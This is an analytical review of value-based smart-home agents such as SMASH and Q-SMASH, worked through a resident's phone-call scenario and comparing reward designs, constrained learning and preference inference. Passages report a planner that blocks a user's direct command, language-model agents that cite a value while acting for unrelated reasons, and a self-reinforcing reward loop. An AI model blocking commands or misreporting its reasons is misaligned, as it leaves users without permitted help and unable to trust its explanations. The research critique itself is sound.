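On the evening of the scenario, Max ranks caring above pleasure and pleasure above conformity. When his boss calls, the agent records that the call is from work. Because pleasure ranks above conformity, a rule then activates the goal of sending the call to voicemail. When his mother calls, a similar rule activates the goal of notifying him, because caring ranks above pleasure. The planner finds that muting the television and letting the phone ring will achieve this goal.

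Each activation rule already includes the comparison between the two values. Someone had to foresee that work calls might interrupt a programme, decide that this would affect pleasure and conformity, and specify what should happen when pleasure ranks higher. Max's ranking only determines which of these prepared responses he gets, and a call from the school would need another rule. The agent's decisions are therefore easy to explain, but they provide little evidence that it could handle a situation nobody had foreseen.

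Deleting harmful goals causes a more serious problem. Voicemail presumably harms conformity, which stands for Max's duty to answer work calls. Rahimi and colleagues specify that SMASH deletes any goal that harms a listed value, regardless of the value's rank, so it should delete the voicemail goal even though conformity is last on Max's list. It would also delete the goal of letting the phone ring, because that would interrupt the programme and harm pleasure, which is also on the list. The agent would then have no goal for the call. The same problem arises when Max's mother calls, because muting the television harms pleasure and the planner could not use that action.

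When two values conflict, every option harms one of them, so a rule that removes all harmful options leaves none to rank.

The designers could still get the published result by deleting conformity from the list whenever Max is off duty. But the order they give for that evening includes conformity, and deleting it would affect everything else he does. For example, the agent would no longer consider the building's rule against loud music after ten. Alternatively, they could score voicemail as neutral for conformity while he is off duty, but then ignoring the boss would carry no penalty and there would be no conflict to resolve. Rahimi and colleagues don't specify how they scored either call.

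A simple repair would be to compare the options on the most important value on which they differ. When the boss calls, voicemail is better for pleasure and ringing is better for conformity. Pleasure ranks higher, so the call goes to voicemail. When his mother calls, ringing is better for caring, which ranks above pleasure, so the phone rings. This reproduces both decisions without removing any value from the list. But no work obligation, however serious, could then outweigh a small loss of pleasure, so the boss would get voicemail even if the office were on fire and Max were only watching a repeat. The formula in *No Pizza for You* avoids this because a large enough shortfall in one value can outweigh small ones in others, but someone has to choose all the numbers.

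SMASH's sorting step applies only to goals that the agent has activated itself, so it seems not to delete direct commands. But the planning layer still removes harmful actions, and Rahimi and colleagues mention no exception for commands. If Max says "put my boss through tonight" and a ringing phone counts as harming his pleasure, the planner cannot ring the phone and his command fails. They also don't describe how Max would find out why, or how he could insist.

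Max can't teach the agent by overriding it. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge in *Q-SMASH* that SMASH adapts only to values. If Max calls his boss back every evening, the next call still goes to voicemail until someone edits his values or the rules.

The evidence for SMASH consists of this one scripted scenario and four timed runs, which took between 1.9 and 2.5 seconds. Planning took most of that time, while reasoning about values and goals took 0.33 to 0.43 seconds, or about a fifth at most. The timed runs covered playing Canal+ and switching on the television, but neither phone call. The results suggest that the software is fast enough for a home, but Rahimi and colleagues didn't run a user study, so they can't tell whether a resident would agree with what it does.

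### Who writes the impact rules

Rahimi and colleagues do not specify who decides whether an action harms or serves a value. A home with 50 device commands and 19 values has 950 pairs to judge, and more if a command's effect depends on the time or on who is in the room. Someone has to check all of these pairs, although most will be neutral.

Mistakes in these rules can have large effects. For example, a designer might score turning up the heating as negative for a resident who lists concern for the environment, because it uses energy. SMASH's deletion rule would then leave the resident in a cold house, even if they ranked that concern last.

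Getting a ranking from a resident is easier. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people perceive chatbots' portrayals of their values, uses an existing questionnaire whose 57 items produce a score for each of the 19 values. An agent could turn these scores into a default ranking. But the scores wouldn't show which value Max thinks a work call involves, so he could approve of his ranking and still object to how the agent applies it.

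Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, say that relying on a person to interpret actions could be a major drawback for an autonomous agent. They replace that person with BERT, an older language model, and a classifier trained on texts labeled with the values they promote or demote. The system estimates an action's effect on each of the 19 values from a written description of the action.

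Their agent then combines these estimates with the importance of each value. It also adjusts the importance of values that belong together or pull in opposite directions. For two values with importance a and b, the combined importance before normalisation is:

a + b + c × a × b

The coefficient c is −0.25 for values in the same group, +0.25 for values in opposite groups and 0 for values in adjacent groups. Two values in the same group, each with an importance of 0.4, therefore count for 0.76 together instead of 0.8, which reduces double counting. The agent scores an action's benefits and harms separately, then subtracts the harm score from the benefit score. A harm therefore lowers an action's score without ruling the action out, which avoids the problem with Max's voicemail. The demonstration simulates voters choosing between Britain's two main parties. The party summaries are longer and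 more explicit about values than a command to dim a lamp.

Newer language models can label values fairly well, at least in moral dilemmas. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 people checked a model's labels on 120 dilemmas, half of them based on Schwartz's theory. On that half, they agreed with the model 83.5 per cent of the time on average. Disagreement roughly one time in six is tolerable for research data, but would be annoying in a home that acts on the labels every day. Even a label that most people accept might be wrong for Max.

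### Language models that weigh values

An agent that uses a language model can judge actions against values as situations arise, without a complete set of impact rules. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which it uses as a baseline. The model proposes several actions, evaluates how well each matches a given set of value preferences, and selects the best match. For Max, this could produce a sensible response to the school's call even if no one had written a rule for it.

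The recent system most similar to SMASH is ValuePlanner, which *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in a simulated household. A language model proposes goals and evaluates them by how well they serve a weighted set of values. Fast Downward, the planner that SMASH uses, then looks for a sequence of actions to achieve the goal. If it finds none, the language model must revise the goal. This check is useful because language models often propose actions that are impossible in the current state of a home.

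ValuePlanner multiplies the gain in each value by a numerical weight and adds up the results, so it can accept a small loss in one value for a larger gain in another. But the weights represent the agent's own personality, not a resident's priorities. The agent is alone in the simulated home, so the researchers merged benevolence and conformity into a single value called stewardship. In Max's home, that would remove the distinction between caring for his mother and obeying his boss. An agent that served a resident would need to separate the two values again and base its weights on that resident's priorities.

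Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, put a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in charge of a robot that simulates a vacuum cleaner. The robot takes ten pictures of the room as it turns, and the model decides whether it should clean, keep observing or return to its dock. The model's instructions are to keep the home clean while respecting the homeowner's values. In a real living room, the robot waited while someone watched television, because of the noise. It started cleaning when the person was looking at a phone, and it decided not to clean near a lively dog, which it might have hurt or frightened.

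These are reasonable decisions, but the homeowner never stated any values, so the model had to guess them from the pictures. Someone who wanted quiet while reading messages would not have got it. After trying the system on selected images, Abbo and colleagues observed it in only these three situations in the home, and they didn't measure how often it was right. They suggest adding residents' stated habits and preferences to the prompt. In the earlier *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) found that even the best model they tested agreed poorly with people about which elements of a home image were relevant.

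Stating values doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 artificially generated household scenes. In one, a hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot could mop up the water for safety or comfort the woman. The researchers first let each model choose freely, then told it which value to prioritise.

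The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when the requested value matched their own first choice, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. Random guessing would have achieved about 20 per cent. The models did little better when they could correctly identify which value an action served, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the failure. By default, they tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines over privacy, so they would be especially likely to ignore a resident who ranks privacy first.

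Most of the models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the dataset, its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18 to 78 per cent. However, the test scenes came from the same generation process as the training scenes. On a separate set of value questions without robots, overall accuracy rose only from 48 to 53.5 per cent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a related weakness in language models choosing between courses of action based on Reddit posts. The models could reliably match actions to values, but became less consistent when they had to act as a person holding those values.

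Language models also complicate the argument that value-based actions are easy to explain. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Telling them to act on a particular value changed their behavior, but they sometimes mentioned the value and then followed an unrelated cue. For example, an agent instructed to act on universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, clicked on discounts. If SMASH explains that a call rang because family ranks above pleasure, Max can check the rule that activated the goal, whereas a language model could give him the same explanation after choosing the action for some other reason.

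## Learning behaviour on top of a value-based plan: the Q-SMASH design

SMASH can't learn from what Max does, so its designers developed Q-SMASH to address this. People don't always act on their values, and this isn't necessarily a fault, so Rahimi and colleagues argue that a home agent should respond to what people do as well as what they value.

Rahimi and colleagues therefore add a learning layer to SMASH's four layers (value reasoning, goal reasoning, planning and acting). It sits between planning and acting, where it receives an action the planner chose to suit the resident's values and can replace it with another. They also expect the values to help the learning. A Q-learning agent with an empty table has to try many actions before it finds good ones. If it starts from SMASH's plans, it should need less trial and error, which matters in a home because the errors affect residents.

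### Inside the learning layer

For each decision, a component called the decision maker chooses between an action from the planner and one from a predictor. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a threshold, ε (epsilon), the agent uses the predictor's action; otherwise it uses the planner's. With ε at 0.1, the predictor supplies about one action in ten.

This is a variant of epsilon-greedy choice, a standard method in which an agent tries something at random with probability ε. Designers often lower ε as the agent learns, but in Q-SMASH it has to rise, because the agent is supposed to follow the planner at first and rely on prediction later. Rahimi and colleagues specify that ε changes after each episode (one run through a scenario such as Max's evening) and that the change can depend on time or the number of steps, but they give no formula or starting value. If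 ε started at 0.1 and closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap to 1 after each call, the predictor would supply about two thirds of the actions after 20 calls and 93 per cent after 50.

The predictor could try a random action and see how the resident reacts, look up the best action in the Q-table, or use a deep-learning model. Rahimi and colleagues choose the simpler method of asking the resident, who replies through his phone. The agent treats the reply as the best action.

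Combined with a rising ε, this means the agent asks Max more questions over time. If ε reached 1, it would ask him about every call. This is odd because Rahimi and colleagues held in the project's first paper, on SMASH, that a smart home should ideally minimise direct input from its users. It is especially awkward for phone calls, since asking Max on his phone whether it should ring already interrupts the programme.

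Asking has an advantage that Rahimi and colleagues don't discuss, which is that Max's reply gives the agent different evidence than a log of the calls he answered. If he tends to pick up by reflex and regret it, the question gives him a moment to think, and he may choose voicemail. The agent could then distinguish him from a man who answers the same calls gladly. It would learn less about a man who answers because he is afraid of his boss, since he would probably tell the agent to let the call through.

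### What earns a reward

The reward function compares the planner's action with the predictor's, which in this design is the user's reply.

| Where the action came from | Does the user agree with the planner? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The agent doesn't ask | +1 for the planner's action |
| User's reply | Yes | +5 for the action they agree on |
| User's reply | No | +5 for the user's action, −5 for the planner's |

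Rahimi and colleagues include the small reward so that the table keeps learning from the value-based plans. They take agreement as a sign that the user's behaviour fits his values in that situation, and disagreement as a sign that he prefers to depart from them. The penalty of −5 is meant to reduce the influence of values on how the system adapts. But the penalty is the same if Max disagrees with the planner only because SMASH has classified work calls under the wrong value.

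The +1 doesn't depend on anything Max does afterwards. The reward function's inputs are the two actions, which one the agent used, and the current situation. If the agent sends the boss to voicemail and Max calls back a minute later, voicemail still earns +1. So although the layer is meant to learn from behaviour, it ignores overrides and learns about Max only from his replies to its questions.

The last component, the Q-update, converts the situation and the action from text into a position in the Q-table and applies the Q-learning formula. After a disagreement, it changes two cells. One is for the planner's action. Because the user rejected that action, the component has to calculate the situation it would have led to.

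Rahimi and colleagues describe the table's situations by the states of devices, but in SMASH the caller's identity is a separate item in the agent's beliefs. If Q-SMASH leaves the caller's identity out of the table, calls from Max's boss and from his mother would share a row whenever the television was playing, and his replies about one would affect the other. The calculations below assume that the boss's calls have their own row.

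### Three disagreements about the boss's call

Suppose Max's boss calls on three evenings. Each time, the planner proposes voicemail, as in the SMASH scenario, and Max tells the agent to let the phone ring. Rahimi and colleagues don't specify a learning rate or a discount factor, so this example uses 0.5 for the learning rate and 0 for the discount factor. Both Q-values start at 0, and each update moves a Q-value halfway from its old level to the latest reward.

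| After disagreement | Q-value of "ring" | Q-value of "voicemail" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 4.375 | −4.375 |

If Max has been promoted and now wants these calls, the table reflects his new preference after three evenings, without anyone editing his values or the impact rules.

### How a rare exception takes over the table

The reward rule works less well for a man who values leisure as much as he says but makes exceptions. Suppose the agent consults Max on half of his boss's calls. In nine consultations out of ten he chooses voicemail, and in the tenth he chooses "ring" because of something urgent at work. *Q-SMASH* doesn't include this case. The figures that follow come from applying its rewards here, with the same learning rate and discount as before.

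The value of voicemail changes on every call. On 50 per cent of calls the agent doesn't ask, and voicemail earns +1. On 45 per cent Max agrees with the planner, and it earns +5. On the remaining 5 per cent he disagrees, and it earns −5. The average reward is:

0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × (−5) = 2.5

Over many calls, the Q-value of voicemail fluctuates around 2.5. The value of "ring" changes only when Max asks for it, which happens on one call in twenty, and then the reward is always +5. After n such requests its value is:

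5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The value for "ring" rises towards 5 and never falls, because the reward function leaves it unchanged when Max chooses voicemail. An agent that followed the table would eventually let almost every call from his boss ring, although Max wants nine out of ten to go to voicemail.

The table's values for the two actions are based on different evenings. The value for voicemail is based on all of them, but the value for "ring" is based only on those when Max wanted the phone to ring, so it is too high for a typical evening. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent would also let the phone ring on some quiet evenings and receive a poor reward, which would correct the estimate.

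The small reward for the planner's action adds to the problem. If voicemail's score is 2.5 after an agreement and the agent then follows the planner without asking, the +1 reward lowers the score to 1.75. Rahimi and colleagues meant this reward to support the value-based plan, but it lowers voicemail's score whenever that score is above 1.

Other settings would help only a little. With a learning rate of 0.1, "ring" would pass 2.5 after Max had asked for it seven times, which takes about 140 calls. If the agent consulted him on every call, voicemail would average 4, but "ring" would still approach 5. A discount above 0 would add the value of later events to both actions, but Max's choice of voicemail would still not lower "ring".

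Q-SMASH as published avoids this outcome because, when the agent uses the predictor, it asks Max instead of acting on the table. He can let the exceptional call through and send the others to voicemail. But this also means the table has no effect on what the agent does. Although the paper reproduces the standard Q-learning algorithm, which uses the Q-values to choose actions, the algorithms for the layer's own components only update those values.

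The Q-values would start to matter if the designers replaced the question to Max with one of their other options, such as looking up the best action in the table. They would then also need to change the reward function, which gives +5 to any action from the predictor, whether or not the user had a say in it. Otherwise, once "ring" had the highest value in the table, the predictor would keep selecting it. Each selection would raise its value and lower voicemail's, and Max could no longer influence either. A deep-learning predictor would also receive +5 for its own guesses. Those guesses might not reflect Max's habits, since Han and colleagues found that household-robot models often stick to their default value preferences when told to prioritise something else.

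### Whether values still constrain the agent

In SMASH, the planner discards any action that harms a listed value. In Q-SMASH, however, the agent receives Max's reply after the planner has finished, and Rahimi and colleagues don't describe a later check that could reject it. The acting layer has rules about how device commands affect values, but nothing in the account of SMASH indicates that this layer can block a command on those grounds.

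This is partly an improvement for Max. SMASH could block his request to put his boss through, but when Q-SMASH prompts him about the call, he can choose "ring".

But it also means values only give the agent a starting point. They determine nearly everything it does while ε is low, and their influence shrinks as ε rises. When ε is high, the planner's action is mostly used for comparison with the user's reply. Values still help to select the agent's goals, and so affect which decisions reach the learning layer, but they no longer determine the outcome of those decisions. The paper's claim that Q-SMASH learns behaviour while respecting human values therefore holds better in the first weeks than later.

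A starting point is probably enough for phone calls, where Max is the person most affected and a mistake means he has to call someone back. It is less adequate for a front-door lock or a camera, which can affect other people in the house. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that software should keep revising ethical preferences as people and situations change, and distinguishes these preferences from an outer envelope of safety and compliance constraints. Q-SMASH allows revision but has no such envelope.

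### Evidence and later work

Rahimi and colleagues report no experiment with Q-SMASH. They mention training the learning layer by repeating a scenario, but they don't say how many repetitions it needed, what the Q-table contained afterwards or how any user responded. Their conclusion that the system makes more accurate decisions is therefore a prediction. They could have exposed the problem with "ring" in a small test, by simulating a user who makes occasional exceptions and printing the Q-table after a few hundred calls.

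The paper describes how the agents would connect to real devices through Home'In, the platform that SMASH also uses. As a next step, it proposes a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of storing each one in a table. This would help with the large number of situations in a home, but it would not remove the bias towards exceptions, because the network would learn from the same rewards.

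The designers' later work seems to have gone in other directions. Iago Felipe Trentin, the second author, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Human-centered Adaptation of Smart Environments*, on SMASH. Its abstract covers value reasoning, the agent's architecture and the multi-agent system, but doesn't mention a learning layer. Hamed Rahimi, the first author, now works on human-robot interaction at Sorbonne University. His staff page, ISIR's *Hamed Rahimi*, lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on robots and vision-language models, but no follow-up to Q-SMASH. He is still interested in adapting to individuals, though. In *USER-VLM 360*, Rahimi, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) criticise existing vision-language models for social robots because these models treat users generically.

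Olivier Boissier, another of the designers, co-supervised a thesis that is closer to the subject. In *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, Chaput (2022) uses symbolic judgments to guide reinforcement learning. Moral values then influence the learning itself, whereas in Q-SMASH they produce a plan that learning gradually displaces. An agent trained this way could keep adapting without its values losing influence, although someone would still have to decide how the judgments should treat a resident who regularly acts against those values.

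### Repairing the reward rule

The bias towards exceptions has a fairly simple remedy. When Max chooses voicemail, he also turns down "ring", so "ring" should receive −5. The other rewards can stay as they are. With the same learning rate and discount, and with the agent still consulting Max on half the calls, the long-run averages are:

| How often Max says "ring" when asked | "Voicemail", both rules | "Ring", original rule | "Ring", revised rule |
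|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 2.5 | 5 | −4 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | −1.5 | 5 | 4 |

"Ring" ends up ahead in every row under the original rule, but under the revised rule it leads only in the last, where Max usually wants it. With the revised rule, "ring" overtakes voicemail when he chooses it in about 53 per cent of consultations. This threshold is slightly above half because the planner's +1 still gives voicemail some support. It would be 58 per cent if the agent consulted him on only one call in ten, and 50 per cent if it asked every time. Stated values would therefore carry more weight when the agent had less evidence about behaviour, which seems a sensible way to combine the two.

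These averages don't show, however, that a single exception can change the agent's next choice if the learning rate is high. Suppose the values are 2.5 for voicemail and −4 for "ring" when Max makes one of his exceptions. With a learning rate of 0.5, that single reply changes them to −1.25 and 0.5, so an agent acting on the table would let the next call ring too. With a learning rate of 0.1, they change only to 1.75 and −3.1, and it takes five such replies in a row to change the agent's choice. The revised rule therefore also needs a low learning rate, although the agent will then take a little longer to adapt when a resident really has changed his mind.

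Even then, the agent would learn what Max usually wants and apply it to the exceptional evening too, because a single row in the table can't produce different actions on different evenings. The agent needs information that tells those evenings apart, such as whether the boss has already called twice in the last ten minutes. It could also ask Max whether his answer applies just to tonight or from now on, and leave the table unchanged if it is just for tonight. This would take one more tap on the screen, but it would distinguish an exception from a change of mind much faster than counting replies.

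The reward function could also account for overrides. Voicemail would earn its +1 only if Max let the decision stand, and −5 if he called back within a few minutes. The agent would then learn something from the half of the calls it handles without consulting him. The reward for silence should probably be small, since Max may not have noticed the missed call.

A larger change would be to revise Max's value order in response to his behaviour, instead of keeping a separate table of actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how agents can learn from human demonstrations both how well options satisfy each value and how each person ranks the values. If Max kept asking for his boss's calls, such an agent might move conformity above pleasure on weekday evenings. Max could read that change and object to it, which he can't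 easily do with a Q-value of 4.375. The new order would also apply to work messages the agent had never handled.

However, the same replies support more than one revision. Perhaps conformity should rank higher, or perhaps work calls belong under caring, because Max answers them to help his colleagues. Either change would make the phone ring, but ranking conformity higher would also make the agent stricter about the building's rule against loud music, which has nothing to do with his colleagues. A similar problem arises in one of the paper's tests, a route-choice scenario inspired by Shanghai's road network, where correlations between values make it harder to learn what an agent cares about.

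The agent could avoid guessing by showing Max the mismatch before it changes anything. *Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to food shopping, with a tool that points out where people's purchases depart from their stated values and recommends ways to align them. For Max, the agent could report that he has asked to take most of his boss's calls this month, and ask whether work should now come before leisure on weekday evenings. He might say yes, or he might realise how many evenings he has been spending on work and tell it to keep sending the calls to voicemail.

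## Other ways to combine behaviour and stated values

Max can settle a mismatch about his boss's calls once the agent shows it to him, but a home agent also makes many small decisions that nobody wants to discuss. In Q-SMASH, stated values lose influence over those decisions as the agent learns. A designer who wants to prevent this can turn the values into fixed limits or give each one a weight that depends on the situation. Another approach is to treat both what Max says and what he does as evidence of what he wants. The agent can then estimate how uncertain it is and use that to decide when to ask him.

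### Values as limits on what the agent learns

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps rewards and values separate. The reward can still come from behaviour. For each stated value i, the designer adds a cost Cᵢ, which grows when the agent acts against that value, and a limit dᵢ. The agent then looks for the rules of action that solve:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected Cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every value i

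Suppose Max will accept at most two work interruptions a week. His boss calls on five evenings a week, and the agent gets a reward of +1 for each call it lets ring, because Max usually picks up. The agent would let all five calls ring without the limit, but the limit keeps it to an average of two a week, however often Max answers.

A common way to find such rules is to penalise the agent by an amount, λ, for each unit of the quantity being limited. This penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The agent finds λ itself once the designer has set the limit, whereas the designer had to choose λ in the trade-off between comfort and energy.

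If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 for each interruption over the limit, it reaches 0.3 after the first week, then 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 after the next three. In the fifth week the penalty for letting the phone ring exceeds the reward, so every call goes to voicemail. The agent is then two interruptions under the limit, and λ falls to 1.0, where both actions score the same. By then the agent has broken Max's limit in each of the first four weeks. That is tolerable for phone calls but not for a front-door lock, where the designer would have to remove forbidden actions before learning starts.

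A limit on the total also doesn't determine which calls get through. If the agent can't tell an urgent call from a routine one, it may use up the allowance by Tuesday and silence an emergency call on Thursday. Forbidding individual actions avoids this, but two prohibitions can together rule out every option, as happened in SMASH with the boss's call.

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin describe an earlier method that always leaves the agent at least one policy to choose. It first finds the policies that do best on moral rewards, then picks the one that does best on the task. The agent therefore never gives up any moral reward for a better result on the task, however large the gain. Chaput and colleagues object that this method ignores users' preferences and context.

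Limits suit privacy well because residents can often state them as plain permissions and prohibitions. In *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) rate each possible action, such as sharing data with the developer of a third-party skill, from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). Actions rated near −1 become prohibitions and those rated near 1 become permissions. The list of rules can be short, and they cite research that condensed more than 800 privacy preferences into 17 such rules.

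Most people never fill in such a list, so the system predicts the missing numbers. It finds users whose known answers are close to the resident's and averages their answers to each question the resident left blank. This is a sensible way to produce a first draft, but a resident who agrees with those users about everything except cameras would get the other users' rule about cameras and have no reason to notice until it affected them.

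An agent that refuses a request must also be able to explain why. *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents in simulated homes, includes requests that an agent can't fulfil, for example because the times in them contradict each other. The agent has to gather evidence from the home, identify the constraint and tell the user about it, whereas SMASH has no such step.

### Weights that change with the situation

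A softer arrangement lets values compete. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each objective and adds them up with weights that depend on the context x:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ(x) × Qᵢ(s, a)

A thermostat might have two objectives, comfort and energy saving, whose weights add up to 1. The comfort weight is normally 0.5 and rises to 0.7 when someone is ill.

| Setting | Comfort | Energy saving | Score on a normal day | Score when someone is ill |
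|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 19.5 degrees | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.605 |
| 21 degrees | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The agent holds 18 degrees on a normal day and 21 when someone is ill, which seems reasonable. But the weights are hard to set. Increasing the comfort weight from 0.55 to 0.56 raises the temperature by three degrees, and increasing it further, even to 1, changes nothing. No choice of weights would make the agent choose 19.5, although many households would settle on that compromise.

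Chaput and colleagues similarly object that the resulting policy doesn't vary linearly with the weights, so users can struggle to get what they want. They add that blended objectives make behaviour harder to explain and leave too much of the choice to engineers. Some preferences can't be expressed as fixed weights at all. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that when a user's utility isn't a weighted sum, combining the objectives in advance makes the reward non-additive, and many learning methods require additive rewards. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can also switch policy when the user changes their mind, without going out of service.

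Chaput and colleagues built a system that keeps the objectives separate and uses thresholds instead of weights. They tested it in a simulated energy grid, where each agent manages a building's supply from its own battery, a shared local grid and the national grid. The four objectives are well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. The rewards come from software "judges", one for each objective, which Chaput had developed with Boissier and others.

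In a training phase, five versions of the agent explore different trade-offs. One weights all four objectives equally. Each of the others gives one objective a weight of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other three. These weights only help the agent find a varied set of actions, and the user never sees them.

Users instead state the lowest result they would accept for each objective, as a percentage of the best theoretically possible. They can also give alternatives, such as at least 60 per cent on both ecology and well-being, or 80 per cent on ecology and only 50 per cent on well-being. If the scores in the thermostat example are treated as these percentages, a resident who asked for 60 per cent on comfort and 50 per cent on energy saving would get 19.5 degrees.

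If at least one action meets the thresholds, the agent acts without asking. If none does, the agent classifies the situation as a dilemma and shows the user a short list of options. The user picks one and sets a minimum and maximum for each sensor reading to define the context in which the choice applies. When a later dilemma falls within those bounds, the agent repeats the choice.

In a 10,000-step simulation, the system asked the user to define a context 42 times, mostly near the beginning. At each step it started with 45 candidate actions, dropped those that another action matched or beat on every objective, and then removed near-duplicates, which left an average of four. These numbers are encouraging for a household that doesn't want constant questions, but the user was one of the researchers and knew what the sensor readings meant.

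Users may also set thresholds too high for the agent to meet. When the researchers tried 20 random sets of weights, every resulting policy scored only around 0.2 out of 1 on the environmental objective, so a user who insisted on 60 per cent for the environment would probably face a dilemma in almost every new context. Deschamps warns in *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, the summary of a doctoral project with the same research group, that an agent's behaviour is highly sensitive to the objective it maximises, so errors in the judges' rewards could also have a large effect.

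The larger difficulty for Max is that a context consists of sensor readings. The agent could learn to send his boss's calls to voicemail while the television is on, but no sensor detects that a delivery has gone missing at work. The system also repeats a stored choice without checking it against what the user does afterwards. Chaput and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn from questionnaires and everyday behaviour, but they question whether people want a system that watches everything they do to infer their moral values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues are also working on agents that adapt to different users' value systems, in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

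### Statements and behaviour as evidence

An agent with limits and thresholds takes the resident's statements at face value, while one that gets its rewards from overrides takes behaviour at face value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose an alternative in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They assume that a person has some true reward function, which the robot can't observe, and that everything the person says or does is a choice that provides evidence about it.

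The robot needs to know which options the person had, and what each option would mean for its own actions. Switching the robot off, for instance, is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. The probability that the person picks a particular option is:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of choice) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option)

The coefficient β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the best option. The robot infers which rewards would make the choices it sees likely. These choices can be statements, corrections or habits, and if they are independent of one another given the true reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

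In Max's case, the hidden fact is whether he endorses answering his boss in the evening, meaning that he would approve of it on reflection. Before Max says anything, the agent might put the chance that he does at 0.5. He then says that leisure comes before work. If 30 per cent of people who endorse answering would say this, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't, the chance falls to 0.3.

Then the agent observes ten calls, of which Max answers eight. Suppose people who endorse answering pick up 90 per cent of the time. The agent also needs to know how often people pick up when they don't endorse it. If that figure is 60 per cent, the odds that Max endorses answering are:

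(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.6)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.4)² ≈ 0.69

These odds correspond to a chance of 0.69 / 1.69, or about 0.41. The ten calls have raised it from 0.3, but the agent still slightly favours Max's statement. If people who don't endorse answering picked up only 20 per cent of the time, the same ten calls would raise the chance above 0.99.

| How often people answer without endorsing it | Chance that Max endorses it, after 8 of 10 calls | After 80 of 100 calls |
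|---|---|---|
| 20% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the calls count against endorsement, because Max answers 80 per cent of them, which is closer to 75 per cent than to 90. More data makes the agent more certain in every row, but the rows lead to opposite conclusions. The assumed rate is a normative assumption (an assumption about when behaviour is a mistake by the person's own standards), and a log of Max's calls doesn't contain it.

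The simplest version of the formula optimistically assumes that, with two options and a positive β, a person always picks the better one more than half the time. The model therefore rules out a man who answers 60 per cent of the calls he would rather ignore, however strong his habits or his fear of his boss. If the β that makes endorsers answer 90 per cent of calls also applied to people who felt just as strongly the other way, they would answer only 10 per cent, and Max's eight answered calls would leave practically no doubt that he endorses answering them. To allow for habit or pressure, the designer has to add it to the model explicitly.

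Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The robot usually also has to guess which options the person had, and it can guess wrong. For example, it might assume Max could have ignored the phone even if his contract requires him to be on call.

A second source of evidence helps most when its ambiguities differ from those of the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining such sources narrows down the possible rewards. But it adds that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same, and suggests collecting data from several environments. For Max, that could mean looking at what he does with calls from a former boss who no longer has any power over him.

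### When the sources contradict each other

Multiplying probabilities works badly if the model behind one of the sources is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A model that takes her words literally assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one based on her choices assigns a high probability to cake, so at least one of them must be wrong.

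The product of the two likelihoods can then be highest for an answer that neither source supports. Suppose one model gives cake a likelihood of 0.9 and toast 0.0001, the other model gives the reverse, and both give pasta 0.01. The product is 0.00009 for cake and for toast but 0.0001 for pasta, so pasta comes out as the most probable answer.

Averaging the two rewards has a different fault, which is that it can select an option that is best under neither. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to book the shortest flight, although she has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her request favours the one-hour flight, and her past choices favour the nine-hour one. Giving money and time equal weight selects the five-hour flight for $2, which might suit her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant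 treat each of the four flights as possibly the one she wants and check with her before booking.

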